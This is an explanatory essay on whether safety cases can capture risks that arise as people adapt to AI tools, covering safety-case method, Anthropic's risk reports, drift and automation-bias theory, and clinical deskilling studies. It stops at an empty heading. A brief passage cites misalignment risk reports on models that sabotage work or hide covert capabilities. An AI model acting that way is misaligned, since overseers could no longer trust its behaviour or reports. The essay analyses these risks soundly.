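# Can safety cases capture the risks that emerge from how people use AI?

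## What a safety case is and why AI developers use them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may run. Since 2024 researchers and some AI developers have borrowed the method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for arguments about security or other properties as well as safety.)

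Safety cases were developed for machines whose use an engineer could describe fairly well in advance. They suit AI tools less well, because people who work with a tool for months may stop checking its output, find ways around its limits, or, under time pressure, use it for jobs that nobody had in mind when their employer bought it. Whether a safety case can capture these risks depends first on what the definition of a safety case covers.

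### A given application in a given environment

A much-cited definition comes from Defence Standard 00-56, the safety rules that the UK Ministry of Defence writes into its contracts. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the standard's eighth issue, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The case must be convincing, valid and possible to follow. The ministry's glossary page, *Safety Case*, uses the wording of an earlier issue, "given operating environment".

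Those last few words limit a safety case to a particular use and setting. A safety case for a helicopter that carries troops over land does not support flying an identical helicopter from a ship. The Ministry makes the general point in a note on failure analysis that a function that works normally can become hazardous when somebody uses the system in a new setting.

The Ministry adds that a safety case runs through the life of the system and covers procedures and people as well as physical components. It also acknowledges that contractors can only partly foresee how a system will be used, and asks them to record their assumptions about neighbouring systems so that others can check them.

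### The parts of the argument

A public library might buy a stepladder so that staff can reach the top shelves. The *claim* is that the ladder is safe for this job. The *evidence* might be the maker's load test and a record of monthly inspections. Neither shows much by itself, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The ladder could break or slide, or the person on it could overbalance. The load test shows that the ladder is unlikely to break, the rubber feet keep it from sliding, and a handrail helps the person keep their balance. The *context* is the reading room, with its level floor and adult staff. The *assumptions* are statements that the argument needs but nobody has proved, such as that whoever climbs the ladder keeps one hand free.

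Suppose the library cuts a staff position, and the remaining staff start carrying armfuls of books up the ladder to save trips. The load test is still accurate, but the assumption that staff climb with a free hand is now false, so the claim is no longer supported.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes real cases as hierarchies of such steps, each justifying a claim from evidence or from smaller claims. One of Rushby's examples is an argument that some element of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. That argument works only if there is no fourth mode, just as the library's argument works only if there is no fourth way to get hurt on a ladder. Such arguments are inductive, so they can strongly support a claim but not prove it, and some doubt always remains about whether the list is complete.

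Two notations are in common use for drawing these arguments as diagrams. The British firm Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rushby says they differ visually mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, while CAE puts more weight on justifying each step and GSN on the structure of the whole. He also complains that GSN's boxes for context and assumptions had no well-defined meaning, and that specialists were still debating the context boxes. This matters because context and assumptions are where a safety case usually records how people will use a system. Engineers also use those boxes to record other interactions. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* suggests an assumption as one way to note that system A is safe only while system B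 is in a certain configuration.

### Hazard, residual risk and ALARP

A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm. A half-open ladder is a hazard, and a fall from it is an accident. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. The Ministry allows those measures to include human factors as well as technical controls, so an estimate of residual risk may depend on a person noticing a fault and stepping in. If that person stops looking, the estimate is wrong even though the machine hasn't changed.

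Employers in Britain must usually reduce risks to life until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than remove them entirely. The Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace regulator, sorts risks into three bands, which the Ministry also uses. For broadly acceptable risks, a company can make its case by following current codes and good practice. It must reduce intolerable risks whatever the cost. For risks in between, it must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit could justify, so a measure that costs only slightly more than it is worth is still required. In the Ministry's scheme, only a designated accountable person can judge that a risk is ALARP, and the safety case exists to support that judgement.

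### From rules to goals

Under older safety regulation, the regulator usually specified a design rule or a test, and the company showed that it had complied. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets a goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and has to argue that it has done so. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries. They report complaints that companies could comply with prescriptive rules without properly understanding their risks, and that such rules could hold back new technology.

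Prescriptive rules have a better record than those complaints suggest. Rushby thinks they work well in building codes. The guidelines for airliner software keep some prescriptive elements, and as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements that the software carried out. But such rules are based on experience with past systems, which becomes less useful as new systems differ more from them.

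Britain moved to goal-based safety regulation after a series of disasters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail accident of 1988. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of its safety standard in 1996. High-rise housing adopted them most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

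According to Sujan and colleagues, Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, thought a safety case should primarily assure the operator itself that it had gone through its risks systematically, and secondarily satisfy the regulator. Operators have not always kept to that order. Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, accept that it can decay into a bureaucratic exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. They also accept that industries adopted safety cases because the idea looked sound, not because anyone had shown that it reduces accidents.

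### How the method reached frontier AI

Safety cases are attractive for AI because the technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases would let developers choose whatever methods suit a particular system but still require them to explain why the result is safe enough. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever decides whether to release the system.

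In their worked sketch of such a case, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. The argument is that the system lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. Clymer and colleagues had already discussed this form, called an "inability" argument, in 2024. The evidence consists of capability tests and reports from outside attackers hired to probe the system. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use.

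That scope is much broader than "a given application". Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model's setting will often involve many people using it in open-ended ways, and they allow for assumptions about how people will use the system. But in the sketch, the developer must write a new case only when capability improvements made after release exceed a stated margin, so a change in users' habits would not require one.

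The UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) set up its own safety case programme in 2024. *Safety cases at AISI* adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition and planned "sketches" of safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. The institute's researchers expected the evidence to include test results and facts about the deployment setting and the AI company's internal organisation. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the institute wrote that nobody could yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and that it was unclear even how to word the top claim. Habli and colleagues point out that most of the frontier work so far considers the model separately from any particular place of use.

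### What Anthropic commits to at the end of 2026

By 2024, two developers had included safety cases in their plans. The AI Security Institute noted that Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its mitigations, and that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had sketched "affirmative cases" for more capable systems.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions called for an affirmative case on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) once models passed a threshold for automating AI research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*,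 and published it with two reviews, one of them independent. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of relying only on its judgement about the threshold, and rewrote the policy two weeks later.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must set out which catastrophic threats the company considered, what it knows about its models' capabilities and behaviour, what protections it has, how much risk is left, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is required if a report both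 covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that would stop a reader from judging its conclusions, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for a review.

This is a commitment to publish an assessment, which is weaker than a commitment to hold back any model whose safety the company cannot argue for. The stronger idea appears in a table of industry-wide recommendations, where Anthropic writes that a developer "should make a strong argument" against each kind of catastrophe. Anthropic also says it cannot promise to follow the table unilaterally, but it does make two conditional commitments. If it had a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, it would require such an argument of itself and delay as needed. If it had strong evidence that all its rivals at that level could make such arguments, it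 would match their protections or wait until it could.

Part of the resulting work is a safety case, at least in form. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight numbered claims, two of which split into subclaims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 7, that "threat modeling is sufficient", is the same sort of claim as the library's belief that it had thought of every way to get hurt on a ladder. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the report treats its other two threats, automated research and chemical or biological weapons, less formally.

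Events have already cast some doubt on the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluation organisation METR supported the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

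All of this concerns catastrophic harm. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. People's reliance on AI is considered only in the misalignment threshold, which covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets. Reliance matters there because it would give a misbehaving model more room to do damage. The threshold does not cover a model that performs exactly as it did in testing but whose users have stopped checking it. This gap matters beyond Anthropic because GovAI describes similar frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

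### Four senses of "capture"

Suppose a clinic gives its doctors an AI tool that drafts letters to patients, and the safety case relies on the doctor reading each draft before signing it. After six months of good drafts, the doctors only glance at them before signing on busy afternoons. Saying that the safety case should have "captured" this risk could mean any of four things, and a safety case can do one of them but not the next.

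One is *stating* the risk, which means writing down, in terms that someone could later check, that the letters are safe because doctors read them and that they may stop doing so. The UK Ministry of Defence has a similar requirement that safety case reports contain the assumptions and limitations on safe use.

But a safety case can include only the risks somebody has thought of, so finding them depends on the analysis behind the argument. The Ministry requires contractors to search systematically for hazards from all credible causes, including human factors, but lets them choose the method.

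A clinic might also identify the risk and document it well, but change nothing. Acting on the risk would mean, for example, longer appointments or fewer letters per doctor. The Ministry requires a safety case to identify how to address any remaining shortfall in meeting safety requirements, but someone still has to carry out those measures.

The final task is *keeping the argument true*. In the first month the doctors read every draft, so a safety case that relied on their reading would have been correct. The Ministry requires contractors to maintain the case through the life of the contract, and it lists changes in the operating environment as one source of "counter-evidence", which is evidence that could refute a safety claim. The clinic will have that evidence only if someone measures how long the doctors spend on each letter.

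## What counts as an emergent risk from use

An emergent risk from use arises from how people and organisations adapt to a system over time, and does not lie in any single component. At the clinic with the letter-drafting tool, the danger has grown because doctors now sign letters without reading them, while everyone else there still takes a signature to mean that a doctor has read the letter.

Other problems at the clinic can look much the same to a patient who receives a wrong letter. If the tool writes 50 milligrams where the notes have 5, that is a model error, which a tester could have found before the clinic bought the tool. A doctor who uses the tool to forge prescriptions is misusing it deliberately. A doctor who reads every letter but once clicks on the wrong one has made a slip, and may never repeat it. If people overlook the dose because it appears in small grey type, the interface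 is poorly designed, and has been since the first day of use.

A rough test for an emergent risk is whether it was absent on the first morning of use, with the same software, staff and instructions. The model errors and the grey type were there from the start, but the habit of signing unread letters developed later. In practice these problems combine, since a wrong dose reaches a patient only if the tool errs and the doctor doesn't look. Someone who tests the tool alone will measure only its error rate and miss that doctors have begun signing letters without reading them.

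### Two meanings of "emergent"

Engineers call a property emergent if it comes from the interaction of parts and would vanish if the parts stopped interacting. In ordinary speech the word also suggests surprise, and technical writers often don't separate the two ideas. A flyer from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes emergent properties as ones that belong to no single element and that the designers may not have expected. *Varieties of Emergence*, a philosophical paper, defines "weak" emergence by unexpectedness alone. It reserves "strong" emergence for facts that nobody could deduce from lower-level facts even in principle, and the clinic example involves no such facts.

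Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* explains how this interaction can cause a failure even when every component works correctly. Suppose an engineer verifies that components A and B together deliver a property P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, P can still fail, because C affects how A and B interact in a way the engineer never considered. At the clinic, A could be the drafting tool, B the doctor and C the appointment schedule. The tool and the doctor together produce accurate letters, and the tool and the schedule together let the clinic see more patients. But a tight enough schedule leaves the doctor no time to read the drafts, so the letters may be inaccurate.

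Rushby attributes such failures to ignorance. That is fair where nobody had thought about C, but a sensible person would expect some risks that come from interaction. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to AI and treats safety as an emergent property of people, institutions and technology. Leveson argues that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk, and that this migration is predictable. Designers can prevent some of it, and operators can watch for early signs of the rest.

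Unpredictability is a poor general excuse for leaving these risks out of a safety case. Anyone who has worked in a busy clinic could guess that doctors will start to skim, though not which doctor would skim first or after how many weeks. How much of that detail a hazard analysis can supply is a separate question.

### Rasmussen's boundary

Much of the reason to expect such drift comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The business fails financially past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and performance is no longer safe past the third.

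Within the limits set by cost, workload and safety, people have a good deal of freedom, because instructions don't settle every detail of the work. They try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But workers discover which variations take less effort, and managers reward the ones that cost less. Both pressures move working practices away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so towards the edge of safe performance. A safety campaign can counter this drift, but only while it continues.

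People may not notice how close they have come to an accident, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence and nothing visible happens when one lapses. Suppose a pharmacist also checks the doses in the clinic's letters. Either the doctor or the pharmacist can stop checking carefully without consequence as long as the other continues, but neither can see when both have stopped. Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. A shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which reduced its stability. Other people had changed the docking procedure and put the crew under time pressure. Each was saving time or money in a separate part of the operation. Rasmussen argues that in such a system, a normal variation in one person's behaviour eventually sets off the accident,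 and that if that one hadn't, another probably would have.

Adaptation can also cancel out a safety improvement. Rasmussen cites studies in which road users compensated for anti-lock brakes and for separate bicycle paths. The same could happen with a more accurate AI model if users respond by checking less. They could even end up worse off if the remaining errors are harder to recover from.

Rasmussen's evidence for the model is biased because it relies heavily on accident reports, including those on Bhopal and Chernobyl. A workplace that never drifted, or drifted without an accident, produces no such report. Adaptation also isn't always harmful. Rasmussen describes research on aircraft carriers, where crews that constantly learned and reorganised themselves were highly reliable. The model gives good reason to expect pressure in a particular direction, but it has no numbers, so it can't reliably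 predict how far any one workplace will move.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety specialists distinguish how designers and managers believe people carry out a task (*work as imagined*) from how people actually carry it out (*work as done*). Rasmussen explains that the two always differ because whoever writes an instruction usually considers one task at a time, while the worker has to handle several at once. People therefore almost never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and civil servants can strike by following every rule.

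Operators who depart from the designers' procedure are not necessarily careless. Dobbe notes that they may lack time or have an incentive to depart from it, but experience may also have taught them a safer way. These departures are a problem for safety cases, which usually describe the work as imagined. A safety case can still state that "the doctor reads each draft before signing" long after doctors at the clinic have stopped doing so.

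A workaround is a deliberate departure from procedure to get past an obstacle. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three technical fields, describes an example from cloud computing, where computing power became so cheap that software developers could bypass company procedures, which sometimes made systems less dependable. This can happen without anyone wanting an unreliable system, because the official route is slow and a faster one is available.

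Tools also spread to tasks that nobody planned. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described how Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on articulated buses. Cruise decided to expand, but in an office the spread can happen without any decision. A doctor who has the letter tool open when a long set of test results arrives may try it on the results and find that it summarises them rather well.

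### Bainbridge's ironies

Human review is the usual protection against a tool's mistakes. Its best-known critic is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about control rooms in chemical plants and similar industries in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator must still do whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

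Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly, in few moves, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. This matters most at takeover, when something has probably already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also forget how the process works, since people remember what they regularly use. In 1983, most operators of automated plants had learned by controlling the process manually. Bainbridge worried that automated plants depended on those skills and that later generations would never acquire them.

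Monitoring a machine is itself hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happened for more than about half an hour. Operators also won't monitor a machine effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person monitoring it has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", because they have no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

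Some of these problems carry over to AI tools better than others. A doctor checking a draft letter has something to read and can usually take as long as the schedule allows, whereas a process operator may have to stare at a dial or rescue a runaway process in seconds. Three problems depend much less on the machinery: unused skills fade, something that is usually right is difficult to check, and, as Bainbridge remarked, automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff then took one difficult call after another, and their stress and anxiety rose.

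Bainbridge recommended practice on simulators, but Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures and design can also be ironic, in that they worsen the problems they are meant to solve. At the clinic, if a rule required doctors to tick a box confirming that they had read each letter, they might just tick it out of habit without reading the letter.

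### How warning signs become normal

People would probably stop skimming if every missed error shocked them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can see warning signs for years without being shocked. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket, and *Columbia* was lost in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about both problems long before the accidents.

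Vaughan calls the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers would examine an anomaly and judge the shuttle safe to fly, and when it came back, their decision became the precedent for the next one. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Very unusual incidents seemed unlikely to happen again, and recurring damage looked like the shuttle behaving as predicted. Newcomers who objected learned the reasoning behind the earlier decisions and often accepted it.

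Rasmussen describes people drifting by bending rules, but NASA's staff normalised the O-ring problem while largely following the rules. They believed they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed every procedure. The formal review before each launch relied on the project teams' own analysis, so it passed their judgement up the hierarchy instead of challenging it. An auditor who checks only for compliance could miss this kind of drift.

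Successful flights also affected NASA's spending on safety. The agency hired more safety staff after *Challenger*, but when its budget tightened, the run of safe flights made it seem reasonable to cut those staff again. Vaughan cautions that people looking back from an accident see all the bad decisions but few of the accidents that the reforms prevented. Even so, finding the same pattern twice in one agency, 17 years apart, is better evidence than a single disaster would be.

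### The feedback loop

These mechanisms can reinforce one another. Some invented numbers for the clinic show how.

Suppose a doctor has an hour a day for letters. Without the tool, each letter takes six minutes, so the doctor writes ten. With the tool, reading a draft properly takes three minutes, so ten letters take half an hour. One draft in 200 contains a serious mistake, and a proper reading catches nine in ten of these mistakes.

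1. *The tool performs well.* The doctor finds a serious mistake about once in 220 letters, or roughly once a month.
2. *Checking falls.* The doctor begins to glance at each draft for a minute, which catches only one mistake in five. Now the doctor finds one in every 1,000 letters. The tool seems to have improved, which is a reason to check even less.
3. *Managers raise the target.* They see ten letters finished in ten minutes and ask for 40 a day, which leaves a minute and a half for each.
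4. *Checking can no longer recover.* A doctor who hears of a bad letter elsewhere and wants to read properly again would need two hours, and has one.

Serious mistakes got past this doctor once every 200 working days at the start and about once every six working days by the end. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of letters, but the risk per letter is also eight times higher, even though the model hasn't changed. If the developer now halves the model's error rate, the risk per letter will still be four times what it was at the start.

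The second step, which is the least obvious, is that the doctor judges the tool by the mistakes that checking turns up, so less checking makes the evidence look better. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Kasneci and Kasneci present a perspective without new measurements, but they point out that such failures add errors and also weaken the means of catching them, which makes the loop hard to escape. Over a longer period, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described makes it worse. A clinic that gave its doctors the two hours back might find that some of the younger ones had never learned to write such a letter and couldn't judge one well.

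The loop isn't inevitable, and an organisation has the most choice at the third step, where managers could leave the saved time free or reserve some of it for reading. Frequent, visible mistakes would also help by keeping users alert, so the loop is a greater risk with good tools than with bad ones. David Bates of Harvard University raised the same concern at the National Academies workshop, saying that people may oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Whether they do so in practice needs to be measured.

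### Three hard cases

A reviewer who has seen no errors for months may start approving everything. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a record of unchanged approvals may mean that the model is very good or that the review has become a formality. Planting a few known mistakes in the queue could show which, although Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting a machine if someone artificially makes it fail more often. If the reviewer catches the planted mistakes, the long run of approvals is harmless. If the reviewer misses them but would have caught them a year ago, this is an emergent risk from use. If the reviewer never had the time or knowledge to catch them, the employer designed the job badly and the check never worked. The tool may also have become good enough to need no reviewer. In that case nobody is over-relying on it, but a safety case that counts the review as a protection is still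 wrong.

Risks can also emerge when people use a tool for something its instructions exclude. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S with "Autopilot" on hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla had stressed that drivers had to stay engaged, with their hands on the wheel. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation and disengage for long periods, contrary to Tesla's guidance. It also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, a limit of the technology that would have been present on the first drive.

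A forbidden use falls within the definition if people grow into it through ordinary use. A habit of ignoring the manual that builds up among drivers over months therefore qualifies, but a single driver ignoring it on the first day does not. Not every forbidden use should be called "misuse" and left to the user. Some people ignore an instruction because the tool works well and paying attention is tiring. Their motive differs from that of someone who sets out to do harm, and many other users will share it.

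The last case is a person who talks to a chatbot at home every evening and comes to depend on it emotionally. The person adapts to the system over time, even though no manager is raising targets and there is no official procedure to drift away from. The risk may belong to no single component, since the same chatbot can be harmless company for somebody else. Rasmussen's pull towards least effort also applies, because at two in the morning it is easier to open the chatbot than to wake a friend. As the person sees less of their friends, the chatbot makes up more of their company, which gives them more reason to turn to it. If the developer had trained the model to encourage attachment, there would also be a design fault, but the dependence could develop without one.

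This counts as an emergent risk from use, although Rasmussen, Bainbridge and Vaughan explain only part of it because they mostly describe what happens inside organisations. The clinic can write and maintain a safety case for its own use of the tool, but at home there is no employer to do that, which leaves only the developer.

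## Evidence that people's use of AI changes in unsafe ways

The clinic in the previous section goes wrong because its doctors accept some of the tool's mistakes and check its output less each month. Experiments show convincingly that real people accept a tool's mistakes. Whether they check less over time is much less certain, because most studies measure performance on a single task and few follow the same people at work.

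Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability in the task warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour, distinct from trust in the tool. A programmer who is suspicious of some AI-written code but accepts it to meet a deadline has still over-relied on the tool if the code is insecure. A questionnaire about trust would miss this case. Yet in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), 41 of the 57 health-care studies that measured trust mainly used self-reports.

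### Doctors given faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult their usual reference sources. The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases, but only for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors who were given the erroneous recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors given erroneous recommendations also ranked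 the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group.

If the score averages all six cases and the harm fell only on the three with planted errors, the loss in those three was closer to 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some never looked at the recommendations.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the clinical evidence, points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the result can't show whether training helps. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm that bad advice did to one group with whatever help good advice gave the other. A doctor who would have scored 75% alone might have lost almost nothing from the bad advice. The trial does show that trained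 doctors who were free to ignore the tool left some of its errors uncorrected, and a safety case that relies on their review needs to allow for those errors.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. Real products make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so these numbers don't carry over to a hospital. The experiment also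 had no group that skipped the first ten suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the results.

Automation bias also includes missing what a system fails to flag. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because the group was small and the researchers deliberately filled the set with AI errors. Even so, these readers did worse on those cancers with the tool than without it, which the trial in Pakistan could not establish.

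In another experiment that Sánchez cites, identical wrong advice impaired doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert, so special trust in computers doesn't explain all of this. Having the tool explain itself doesn't reliably solve the problem. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies that dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, features such as heatmaps and confidence scores improved understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that some kinds of explanation added to people's mental load or made them rely on the tool too much.

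### Colonoscopists in Poland and Norway

Testing whether habits change over months is harder. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system was on only on some dates, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,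 found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The odds of finding one were 31% lower after adjusting for differences between the patients.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less motivated and less focused when it is off, but the centres also became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens, so they couldn't rule out that the doctors were in more of a hurry.

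In those same later months, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the earlier unaided rate, though not by a statistically significant margin, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection. Lower rates both with and without AI suggest that doctors were rushing or that the mix of patients had changed, though they would also fit doctors having become less careful whether or not they were using AI. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that detection may just have returned to normal after an unusually good quarter. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

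A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, their final rate did not differ significantly from the first. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

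Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the tool, since it didn't improve their detection rate. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

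The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Polish study is compatible with a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma, and the results for the experienced Norwegians are compatible with anything between a 24% fall and a 12% rise. A fall of 15% would fit both, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, and improvement from two years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill in this group.

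An employer that plans to keep its AI tool mostly needs to know how staff perform when the tool is unavailable, and the Polish study comes closer to measuring that. It is still weak evidence of lost skill, because the caseload changed. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of six endoscopists, reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards.

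*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026), published two weeks before the Norwegian trial, generalises a long way from the Polish result. It treats that result as the clearest real-world case of AI support depressing unaided performance and warns psychologists that the same may happen to them. It also cites a study of 666 people in which frequent users of AI did worse on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. An essay-writing experiment at the MIT Media Lab, which the paper also cites, avoids this problem because the researchers decided which tool each participant used. Participants who wrote with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who used a search engine or nothing, and their writing got worse when the researchers took the model away.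 Van Zyl concludes that relying on AI produces lasting changes in how the brain works, but an essay-writing experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

### Months of ordinary work

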